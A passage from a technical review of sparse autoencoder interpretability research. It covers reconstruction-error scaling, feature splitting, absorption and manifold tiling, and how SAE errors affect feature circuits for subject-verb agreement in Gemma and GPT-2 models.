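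### Tests on the two parts

If nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than linear error, a new SAE should reconstruct it less well. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a 16,384-latent SAE at layer 20, for about 100 million tokens. The two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on nonlinear error settled at an FVU of about 0.59, and the one trained on linear error at about 0.54.

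They then compared how interpretable the new latents were. Llama 3.1 70B explained each latent from the texts that activated it most strongly, then used only that explanation to predict whether the latent would be active on other texts. Across 1,000 random latents from each SAE, the predictions were about five percentage points better for latents from SAEs trained on linear error.

Both differences are in the expected direction but modest. With an FVU of 0.59, the new SAE still captured about 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so this error contains a fair amount of structure that a sparse dictionary can use. The test covered the errors of only one SAE, and an automated score is an imperfect measure of whether a latent has a clear meaning.

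Across all 329 SAEs, regressions on the activation predicted the size of the nonlinear error notably less well than the size of the linear error. By the earlier reasoning about perpendicular features, this suggests that nonlinear error is less like a sparse sum of features than linear error is. The squared length of the full activation was almost perfectly predictable.

The linear and nonlinear errors differed much less in their effect on the model. Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction plus one of the two errors, and measured how much of the lost performance each restored. Both helped roughly in proportion to their size, though the linear error may have helped slightly more. So the part of the error that stays flat as the SAE widens still affects the model's performance.

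However, a rise in loss does not prove that the missing part contains a feature. Engels and colleagues report Gurnee's finding that SAE errors raise the loss more than random perturbations of the same length. Two later studies found that this difference disappeared when SAE errors were compared with perturbations towards another real activation. A model may be sensitive to any displacement along the directions its activations normally occupy, whether or not it uses the information the SAE dropped.

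### Searching the same dictionary more carefully

The encoder is an obvious possible cause of the nonlinear error, since it chooses the active latents in one quick step. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a search procedure called gradient pursuit and left the decoder unchanged. For each activation, gradient pursuit repeatedly adds the latent that best matches the remaining error and readjusts the strengths of those already chosen. It stopped when it had chosen as many latents as the original encoder had used on the same token. Unlike the search in Gao and colleagues' test of the encoder, it could choose latents that the encoder had not chosen.

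On the layer-20 SAEs with an L0 close to 60, gradient pursuit cut total FVU by 3 to 5% but barely changed the fitted nonlinear error, which fell from 0.122 to 0.117. Engels and colleagues suspect that gradient pursuit mainly removed easy linear errors such as shrinkage. If so, most of the nonlinear error comes from the dictionary's directions or from the limit on active latents. But a greedy search can miss the best combination of latents, so the encoder may cause somewhat more of this error than the experiment suggests.

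The new curve for total error was

FVU = 0.136 + 2.342 × W^(−0.272)

Its floor is more than a quarter lower than the original 0.186, although the measured errors changed little. The two curves differ by about 2.5% at 16,384 latents and 13% at 1,048,576, a wider range than the 3 to 5% that Engels and colleagues report. The linear error remaining at infinite width drops from 0.064 to 0.019. A shift this large is a reason to distrust the exact value of either floor. The nearly constant nonlinear error is a firmer result because it appears at the widths measured.

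Information from elsewhere in the model helped more than the better search did. Engels and colleagues used SAEs with 16,384 latents to reconstruct the previous layer's residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs added to it, then predicted the error at layer 20 from these reconstructions. Depending on the component, the reconstructions accounted for only 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. Some of what one dictionary loses is therefore available in the latents of another, and circuit analysis could trace that part instead of leaving it in an error node.

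The layer-20 SAE's reconstruction, x̂, predicted 50% of its nonlinear error. That figure is less impressive than it looks because nonlinear error is defined as x − x̂ minus a linear function of x, so it already contains x̂.

### Other layers, other data and MLPs

The finding that nonlinear error stays flat as SAEs widen comes from two middle layers, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at a fixed L0. Engels and colleagues also examined layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, where nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although *Gemma Scope* has so few SAEs at those layers that the trend is uncertain. It also fell when L0 rose. Allowing more active latents per token can therefore reduce a part of the error that extra width barely changes, but the resulting circuits have more nodes.

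The L0 values weren't exactly equal even in the main comparison, because Engels and colleagues had to use the existing SAE with L0 closest to 60 at each width. Nonlinear error depends on L0, so small mismatches could hide or create a slight slope.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, applied the same measures to SAEs trained only on medical text, again on the residual stream, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than those of *Gemma Scope* and left a smaller error, a larger share of which was nonlinear. This fits the idea that linear error contains many unlearned features. A medical dictionary can use latents for medical features that a general dictionary of the same width leaves out, which should mainly reduce the linear error.

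*Resurrecting the Salmon* can't confirm that nonlinear error stays flat as width grows. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 9B with 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, but they raised the target L0 with width, from 20 to about 650, so either could explain a change in nonlinear error. They trained every SAE on 49 million tokens, or about 47 tokens per latent at the greatest width, far fewer than the *Gemma Scope* SAEs had.

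No published study appears to split the error this way across widths on MLP outputs or transcoders. The same method would apply to an SAE on an MLP's output, with that output in place of x. For a transcoder, the result would depend on whether the regression used the MLP's input or its output. Suppose an MLP with input x computes ReLU(u · x − 1) and writes the result along a direction v, and the transcoder has no latent for this step. The missing term is a nonlinear function of the input, so a linear map from the input can't fully predict it. A linear map from the output could recover it, because the MLP writes the term there along v.

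If the regression predicts a transcoder's error from the layer's input, a feature the transcoder hasn't learned could count as nonlinear error, and one more latent might remove it. The fact that nonlinear error stays flat in residual-stream SAEs as width increases is therefore only weak evidence that it would stay flat in transcoders.

Skip connections can be used to measure part of this, because they can absorb error that is linear in the layer's input. Some of the *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders have them, and Shabalin and Piotrowski added them to pruned neurons. If skip connections helped less as transcoders widened at a fixed L0, the added latents would be taking over the linear part of the reconstruction. Comparing the error that remained with the skip connection at each width would show whether wider transcoders also reduce the rest.

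## What added latents learn: rare, split and curved features

Widening a dictionary lowers its average error, but mostly the same tokens remain the hardest to reconstruct, partly because of what the added latents learn. Some capture features that the narrower dictionary missed. Others split or combine features it already had, or cover a single curved feature more finely.

### Frequent features first

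*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) begins with a simple argument for wider dictionaries. Suppose every feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and one latent is enough to reconstruct it. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, and a feature with one adds only the sparsity penalty λ. Giving feature i a latent therefore lowers the average loss by p_i(1 − λ), where p_i is the fraction of inputs that contain the feature. The best dictionary with N latents covers the N most frequent features, and a wider one also covers less frequent features.

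If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), the loss from uncovered features falls with dictionary width N as N^−α. At α = 0.5, halving this loss requires a dictionary four times as wide. A long tail of rare features would therefore produce the kind of power law seen in width sweeps. It would also explain why some tokens from rare subjects stay hard to reconstruct. Michaud and colleagues note that their model agrees with Templeton and colleagues' 2024 finding that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of their frequency in the data.

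### A theorem on atomic features

A dictionary with too few latents might learn mixtures of features instead of the most frequent ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under certain conditions it still learns many of the true features. They assume that a model builds each representation as

f(x) = A z(x)

The columns of A are the directions of M atomic features. The vector z(x) holds the strengths of these features on input x. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero. The directions may overlap, but no combination of 2K or fewer directions may come close to cancelling out.

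Now take a dictionary with m latents, fewer than M, that uses at most K of them per input. Suppose its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible at that width. Then it contains a close match for every atomic feature i with

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the summed frequency of all features ranked below the m-th, and C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary widens, T(m) shrinks, so the condition holds for a longer list of the most frequent features. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle. The guaranteed list grows slowly. If frequency falls as i^−1.5, its length grows as m^(1/3), so doubling it takes eight times as many latents. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

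The theorem also requires that every input contain exactly K features, that their strengths range over all combinations, and that, of any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. The last condition is needed because no dictionary could separate two features that always occur together. A feature such as "dog" breaks it if it never occurs without "animal". A further theorem covers families made up of a general feature and more specific ones. It guarantees that, for frequent enough families, some latent tracks the general feature and others track the specific ones. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final statements and have published verifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

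These theorems can't show whether the error has a floor, because their assumptions rule one out. If every representation is exactly a sum of K features, M latents are enough to reconstruct them all. Noise or dense structure in the activations, which Gao and colleagues suspected, would violate that assumption.

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions on one model and 69% on the other had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a direction in each of the five wider SAEs. The wider SAEs had about as many broad latents as the narrower ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones. The wider SAEs also used more active latents per input, but Peng and colleagues report that the results hold when this number is fixed at 128.

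Some latents in the narrower SAEs mixed features that wider SAEs separated. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE combined the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations, each of which had its own latent in the 131,072-latent SAE. This is good evidence that widening an SAE can separate features as well as add them. But it comes from text embeddings, and Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test. A transcoder differs even more from their setting because it has to approximate a nonlinear map.

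### Moving latents between dictionaries

A latent with no match in a narrower dictionary may hold new information or be useless. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask test this directly by moving latents from one SAE into another and measuring the change in error. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents and an average L0 between 35 and 44.

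An SAE's output is a sum over its latents, so adding latent j from a wider SAE to a narrower one adds a single term:

x̂_new = x̂_narrow + z_j d_j

Adding a latent to the narrow SAE reduces the error if the SAE lacks that latent's feature, but if it already has the feature, the new SAE reconstructs it twice. For example, a feature of strength 3 that the narrow SAE reconstructed perfectly now appears at strength 6, an error of 3.

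Bussmann and Leask took each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE and added it alone to the 768-latent SAE. They grouped the latents by their cosine similarity to the closest direction in the narrow SAE:

| Closest match in the narrow SAE | Lowers the error | Raises the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| above 0.7 | 281 | 598 | 879 |

They call the 657 dissimilar latents novel. Adding all of them lowered the mean squared error by nearly 10%. The complete 1,536-latent SAE had an error 18% below that of the narrow one, so the novel latents alone accounted for about half the improvement. Adding them also raised L0, so part of that gain may come from using more latents per token.

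The other 879, which Bussmann and Leask call reconstruction latents, mostly repeat what the narrow SAE already has. To use them without double counting, the researchers linked each one to every narrow latent it resembled and swapped whole linked groups. Most swaps raised the error when made alone, but also lowered L0. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account, reports that the swaps improved reconstruction on average. Reconstruction latents mainly reduce the number of active latents needed to represent what the narrow SAE already captured.

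One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the narrow SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.35. The narrow SAE's average squared error was 3.29 on tokens where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The wider SAE reduced these errors to 2.52 and 2.23, or by 24% and 18%. Learning a missing feature can thus reduce the error on its tokens more than on others and still leave it above average.

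The threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, as Bussmann and Leask acknowledge. When Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment with *Gemma Scope* SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, latents changed from helpful to harmful near 0.4. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so the many unmatched latents in the wider SAE are mostly an effect of width. Bussmann and Leask did not test SAEs on MLP layers.

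Some reconstruction latents resembled several narrow latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of colored shapes. A dictionary with three color latents and three shape latents can describe any colored shape using two active latents, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. The wider dictionary is sparser, but its "blue square" latent adds no information beyond the separate "blue" and "square" latents.

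To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E". Its latents closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which suggests that many latents in the wide SAE are at least partly combinations of features that a narrow one also learns. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these combinations don't account for everything the wide SAE learned.

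### When a specific latent replaces a general one

Feature splitting occurs when several specific latents replace a general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". An analyst who finds both can still identify every token that starts with the letter.

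Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists but is inactive on some inputs that contain its feature, where a specific latent covers it. Suppose a model represents the word "short" as s + t, where s means "starts with S", t stands for the word itself, and the two directions are perpendicular and of length 1. A dictionary with one latent for s and another for t needs both to reconstruct "short". If the latent for "short" writes s + t instead, the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive on that word. One active latent then reconstructs the word as well as two did. With decoder directions of length 1, the sum of the activations also falls from 2 to about 1.41. In a TopK dictionary, absorption lets another latent be active in place of the general one.

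Chanin and colleagues found this case in a *Gemma Scope* SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, on the residual stream at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 was active on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", where latent 1085 was active instead. Latent 1085's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the feature. Removing latent 1085 strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of its direction, removing the latent had no significant effect.

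Reconstruction error does not reveal absorption, because the reconstruction can be perfect even when absorption occurs. A circuit graph for "short" would connect the latent for that word to any later latents that respond to the first letter, and the "starts with S" latent would be absent. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the model does not use its first-letter feature on this word.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy dataset with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When one feature occurred only together with another, its latent absorbed the more general feature. The dictionary had a latent for every feature, so insufficient width did not cause the absorption.

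The same study compared *Gemma Scope* SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. It counted a case of absorption when a linear classifier could read the first letter from the activation, every latent for that letter was inactive, and a single other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption was more common in the wider SAEs and at lower L0. The true rates are probably higher, because the count misses cases in which several latents absorb the feature together. The method also does not work after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to another token.

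Peng and colleagues predict that general latents lost in this way return once the dictionary is wide enough. They saw this on one of their embedding models, with a latent for words starting with "a". In a dictionary of 512 latents, it was active on at least 88% of words in each of four groups, such as words starting with "ab" or "ap". With 2,048 latents, the best match was active on less than 40% of words in three of the groups. With 131,072, the best match was active on at least 93% in all four.

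L0, the number of active latents per input, may explain much of this recovery. It was 32 in the two narrower SAEs and 128 in the widest. When Peng and colleagues raised L0 to 128 in narrower SAEs, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. Their result is compatible with more absorption in wider dictionaries when L0 stays low.

The two studies also assume different feature strengths. In the toy dataset of Chanin and colleagues, every active feature has a strength of 1, so one latent can reconstruct two features exactly. Peng and colleagues let the strengths of the general and specific features vary separately. If s has strength 2 and t has strength 1, a latent that writes s + t leaves an error of s unless the general latent is also active. Absorption then increases reconstruction error, which creates training pressure against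 it when the dictionary has enough latents and a high enough L0.

The training loss matters too. Google DeepMind trained its *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs to reconstruct activations with nested parts of the dictionary as well as with the whole. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), this method mitigates absorption. The trend with width in the original *Gemma Scope* may therefore not hold for the newer suite.

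### Features on curves and surfaces

Some features span more than one direction. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2 activations for weekday names formed a circle. Bussmann and Leask found one latent for weekdays in the 768-latent SAE. The 49,152-latent SAE had latents for individual days, and the weekday latent was close to their average. Splitting can therefore also mean that a wider dictionary covers one curved feature in smaller pieces.

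Michaud and colleagues call this "tiling a manifold" (a curve, a surface or a similar shape with more dimensions). On a circle of radius 1 with one active latent per point, a point can lie up to 45 degrees from the nearest of four evenly spaced directions, which leaves a squared error of up to sin²(45°) = 0.5. Eight directions reduce the worst error to about 0.15, and 16 to about 0.04. In Michaud and colleagues' own experiment with ReLU SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling until the dictionary had dozens of latents.

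Tiling competes with the discovery of rare features. Another latent on a common curve lowers the loss slightly on many inputs, while a latent for a rare feature lowers it substantially on a few. To find the best division, Michaud and colleagues assume that n_i latents on feature i leave a loss of n_i^−β, and minimise

Σ p_i n_i^−β, with Σ n_i = N

At the minimum, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, so p_i n_i^−(1+β) has the same value for every feature. With p_i proportional to i^−(1+α), this gives

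n_i ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below −1, so the sum over all ranks is finite and the most common features keep a roughly fixed share of the dictionary at any width. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as N^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features grows in proportion to N and the loss falls as N^−α, as it does without manifolds.

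At α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features, and the loss falls by 11%. Someone running a width sweep could easily mistake such a slow decline for a floor, so tiling may also contribute to the constant term in Gao and colleagues' law. A single manifold can be enough to limit how many features a dictionary finds. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with β well below α and all the others were simple on-off features. A dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

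The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and overlapping features violate these assumptions. The more important uncertainty is whether β is below α in real models.

To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes. Hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, and on the higher-dimensional ones the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But every point on a hollow sphere is the same distance from the center, so the feature always has the same strength. When that distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider varying strength more realistic and call this result probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling.

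Their estimates of α are much less informative. In two *Gemma Scope* SAEs, the frequency of the i-th most active latent fell roughly as i^−0.74 at 16,000 latents and i^−0.57 at 32,000. They take this to suggest an α between about 0.5 and 0.7. But in their formula frequency falls as i^−(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, outside the range their model covers. They also estimate, more speculatively, an α between 0.07 and 0.34 from the scaling laws of language models themselves. Splitting, absorption and tiling also change how often latents are active, so latent frequencies are a poor guide to feature frequencies.

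Tiling should also be detectable, because neighboring latents on a curve have similar directions. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents in the *Gemma Scope* SAEs had a nearly identical neighbor. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbor above 0.97 in cosine similarity, but in the SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, all those neighbors were dead. This is evidence against heavy tiling of simple curves in that layer, but weaker evidence against tiling of high-dimensional manifolds, where even many latents can lie fairly far apart. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs lose rare features to tiling.

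### Mixed latents at low L0

If L0 is too low, a dictionary with the right features can have a higher error than one with the wrong features. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions a and b and strength 1. Out of ten inputs, one contains only a, one contains only b, one contains both and seven contain neither. The dictionary has two latents but can use only one per input. With one latent aligned to each feature, the total squared error is 1, all of it from the input with both. Turning each latent 22.5 degrees towards the other gives each input with one feature an error of 0.146 and the input with both an error of 0.293. The total falls by 41% to 0.586, although neither latent now matches a feature.

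A third latent that writes a + b would eliminate the error without raising L0, if the other two returned to a and b. At low L0, a wider dictionary therefore reduces error by learning the combination. If each input could use two latents, the original two would be enough.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show the same effect with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 features are active at once. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the correct features had an error of 4.88. They also prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. They saw this happen in a smaller example that started from the correct solution.

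A mixed latent gains a positive component of features that often occur with its own feature and a negative component of features that rarely do. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of a Harry Potter feature. Too high an L0 also produces mixed latents, but in the 50-feature experiment many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, while all of them were wrong at an L0 of 5.

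In a real model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average similarity between decoder directions as a sign of mixing. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 dropped below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. On Gemma 2 2B the similarity changed little over a wide range above 200, so the measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one.

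Engels and colleagues compared widths at an L0 of about 60, including at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the least mixing at an L0 of 200 or more. The stitching experiments used an L0 of about 40, though on a smaller model. At these L0 values, some of the improvement from width may come from better combinations of features rather than newly learned ones. Mixed latents might also contribute to the nonlinear error, which fell when L0 rose but hardly changed with width.

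The best L0 also depends on the feature. In *Gemma Scope* SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents in a dictionary and too low for others.

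## Circuits that depend on the reconstruction error: sparse feature circuits

Circuit analysts care about average error and latent quality mainly because they need to know whether a circuit still works when the reconstruction error is removed. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested this on grammar tasks. The circuits lost much of their performance without the errors of residual-stream SAEs, and less without those of MLP and attention SAEs.

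### Building the circuit

For Pythia-70M, which has 512-dimensional activations, Marks and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on the embeddings and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, 64 times the number of dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, they used the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, which have about eight times as many latents as dimensions. In the 2024 version of the paper, they reported that the Pythia SAEs' errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance.

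Their graph has a node for every latent and an error node for each site and token.

The tasks all concern subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do", although the nearest noun is plural. Each prompt has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. A metric m compares the probabilities of the two verb forms, such as log P("are") − log P("is") for the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers".

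The effect of a node a is the change in m when the researchers run the first prompt but give a the value it has on the second:

effect(a) = m(first prompt, with a = a₂) − m(first prompt)

Computing this exactly takes a separate run for every node, so they estimate it from the gradient, which a single backward pass supplies for all nodes:

effect(a) ≈ ∇ₐm · (a₂ − a₁)

The term a is a single number for a latent but a vector for an error node, and the product reduces that whole vector to one score.

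The estimate fails where m responds nonlinearly. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1) and a goes from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Marks and colleagues therefore average the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between the two values of a. Here seven of the ten points have a gradient of 1, so the estimate becomes 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The simple estimate was accurate for most latents and errors but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used the averaged one throughout. They include a node in the circuit if its average effect across prompts exceeds a threshold, and they choose connections similarly.

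### Testing the circuit by ablation

To find out how much of the behaviour a circuit C explains, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value over the dataset. This keeps whatever all the prompts have in common and removes what distinguishes a singular subject from a plural one. They then compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node averaged. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. For completeness they do the reverse, averaging the circuit's own nodes and keeping all the others. A complete circuit should leave a score near 0.

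They measured both on prompts that they had not used to find the circuit. They evaluated only the last two thirds of the layers, because nodes in the early layers often respond to particular words, which may not appear in the test prompts.

SAE circuits with about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and those with about 500 nodes explained most of Gemma 2 2B's. Circuits made of neurons needed around 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to explain half. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison favors the SAE circuits because some of their nodes are error nodes. Each error node in Gemma 2 2B contains 2,304 numbers, so a circuit with ten of them has 23,040 uninterpreted numbers alongside a few hundred latents.

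### Removing the errors

Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes did less damage, but they removed these two kinds only together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of MLP errors. They published the results as curves without stating the values.

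The milder result for MLPs is weak evidence that MLP dictionaries are good, since one MLP layer usually contributes only a small part of the residual stream. Losses in the residual stream can also compound. Suppose each SAE preserves 90% of the signal for "plural subject" and the researchers discard the error at 17 layers in a row, roughly the last two thirds of Gemma 2 2B. Then 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%, of the signal survives. If equally good MLP dictionaries each lose a tenth of what their MLP adds to the signal, and the residual stream stays intact, the total loss is about a tenth. Residual-stream errors can therefore do severe damage even if no single layer's error is large or important.

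The errors can't do the task without the latents. When Marks and colleagues left every error in place but replaced only a few nodes of the circuit with their averages, performance on the task was eliminated. The latents also do the task badly without the residual-stream errors. One possible explanation for both results is that errors in early layers help to compute latents in later ones.

The latents look better in an editing experiment. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then removed the latents that a person had judged irrelevant to profession, 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma, and retrained the final linear layer on the same biased data. On balanced data, the classifiers identified profession with 93% accuracy for Pythia and 95% for Gemma, while their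 agreement with gender fell to 52%, close to chance. The retrained layer could have picked up gender again from the errors, but apparently did so very little. The errors may still have contained information about gender that was harder to read than the information about profession elsewhere. Even so, the result suggests that a circuit with large error nodes can be accurate enough for a useful edit.

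### What the errors contribute to verb agreement

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, looked more closely at Gemma 2 2B's circuit for agreement across a relative clause. They used the same *Gemma Scope* SAEs but selected nodes with the simple gradient estimate instead of the averaged one.

In their replication, Kutsyk and colleagues first found that faithfulness, which is a ratio, can take extreme values when the full model barely prefers the right verb, because the denominator is then close to zero. When they dropped those prompts, keeping 16,433 of about 50,500, the average faithfulness of a circuit with roughly 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the other half, which the average concealed. They don't extend this criticism to the original results,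 because they chose nodes differently in their replication, but it is still a reason to look at faithfulness prompt by prompt.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" then kept every latent in the model and replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages, in all layers except the final two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. This is the clearest published figure for how well this model's latents perform the task without the error terms, and it comes from removing errors at a single token.

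Kutsyk and colleagues suspected that the errors held intermediate steps in the computation of one layer-18 latent, which responds to plural subjects. If so, restoring that latent's original value should have repaired the model even without the errors, but it did not. Restoring about 25 of the most important latents around layers 18 and 19 did much better, raising faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85. When they set the errors to zero instead of their average, restoring 100 latents raised it to 1.0. Their summary describes the damage as completely mitigated, which fits the result with zeroed errors better than the result with averaged errors.

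The restored values come from a run in which the errors were present, so they already include whatever the errors contributed. The experiment identifies a route by which the errors affect the verb, through latents in the later middle layers, but it gives no evidence that the model could compute those latents without the errors. Kutsyk and colleagues also note that a second route might run through the errors alone, which would explain why the repair was incomplete.

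They next averaged the errors over a few neighbouring layers at a time. This did little harm in the early and middle layers, where faithfulness stayed above 0.7. Averaging over eight layers at a time did much more harm, especially in layers 11 to 18, where it reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. Losses that compound from layer to layer would produce roughly this pattern, but Kutsyk and colleagues prefer a different explanation, cross-layer superposition, in which the model builds a feature gradually over several layers and an SAE can capture it only once it is finished. They tried to test this with crosscoders, dictionaries that reconstruct several layers from one shared set of latents, but too many of the latents died in training.

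The simpler alternative is that the errors contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed. Kutsyk and colleagues find it strange that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss a feature as common as grammatical number. This seems less strange if SAEs from the same suite share weaknesses. A wider dictionary might well learn a missed feature, but it would have more trouble learning one spread across several layers.

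A reader of the study raised another objection, using Engels and colleagues' division of the error into linear and nonlinear parts. If the errors' effect comes from the nonlinear part, they may contain nothing of interest and may only keep the activation within the range that later layers can handle. If it comes from the linear part, the errors more plausibly contain features that the SAE has not learned. Kutsyk replied that swapping in the error from the partner prompt, with everything else unchanged, pushes the model towards the other verb, which an error that only kept activations in range would not do. The reader agreed that this weakened the objection, but thought both effects might be present.

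The reply shows that the errors carry information about the prompt, but not that the SAE is missing a feature. If an SAE has a latent for plural subjects but makes it 10% too weak, a tenth of the plural signal stays in the error, and swapping that error would also favour the other verb. Running the restoration experiment separately with the linear and nonlinear errors would help distinguish a missing feature from a weak latent, but Kutsyk and colleagues did not do this.

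### Whether the errors do unusual harm

Ablation can damage a model just by moving its activations away from the values it normally produces. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tried to measure how much of the harm is specific to SAEs. He replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and compared the result with random vectors at the same distance from the true activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions more at every layer, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. Shortening the activation to the length of its reconstruction had almost no effect, so shrinkage did not cause the difference. A gap of more than a factor of two remained when he replaced only a single token's activation, so the cause was not an accumulation of similar errors across tokens either. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

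Gurnee called such errors pathological, but he noted that his comparison may be flawed because his random vectors were isotropic (equally likely to point in any direction) and real activations are not. Suppose activations with 768 dimensions vary almost entirely within 77 of them, and the rest barely affect the model's output. An isotropic vector has on average only a tenth of its squared length in those 77 dimensions. An SAE error is the difference between two vectors that lie mostly within them, so nearly all of its length does too. If the displacements are small enough that KL grows with the square of their length in those dimensions, the SAE error will raise KL about ten times as much as an isotropic vector of equal length, even if the SAE has lost nothing in particular.

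Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that isotropic directions affected the model much less than random directions with the same mean and covariance as real activations. But they moved each activation x towards a random target t, which introduces another bias. A fraction β of the way along, the activation is (1 − β)x + βt, so the move not only adds something new but also weakens everything that was present in x, which an SAE error need not do.

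Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed this bias by using directions given by the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with a matching covariance. Both kinds of direction disturbed the model more than isotropic noise did, but less than moves towards a target. SAE errors no longer looked pathological against this baseline. At layer 6, SAEs with a wide range of L0 values had nearly the same KL as the covariance-matched directions.

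The match at other layers was only approximate and varied considerably, so it is too strong to say that the gap has disappeared. In an earlier write-up of the experiments, Lee suggests that the variation may come from the baseline, from the SAEs or from peculiarities of certain layers. The averages can also hide differences between tokens. Gurnee found that many reconstructions did about as much harm as random vectors, while others did far more.

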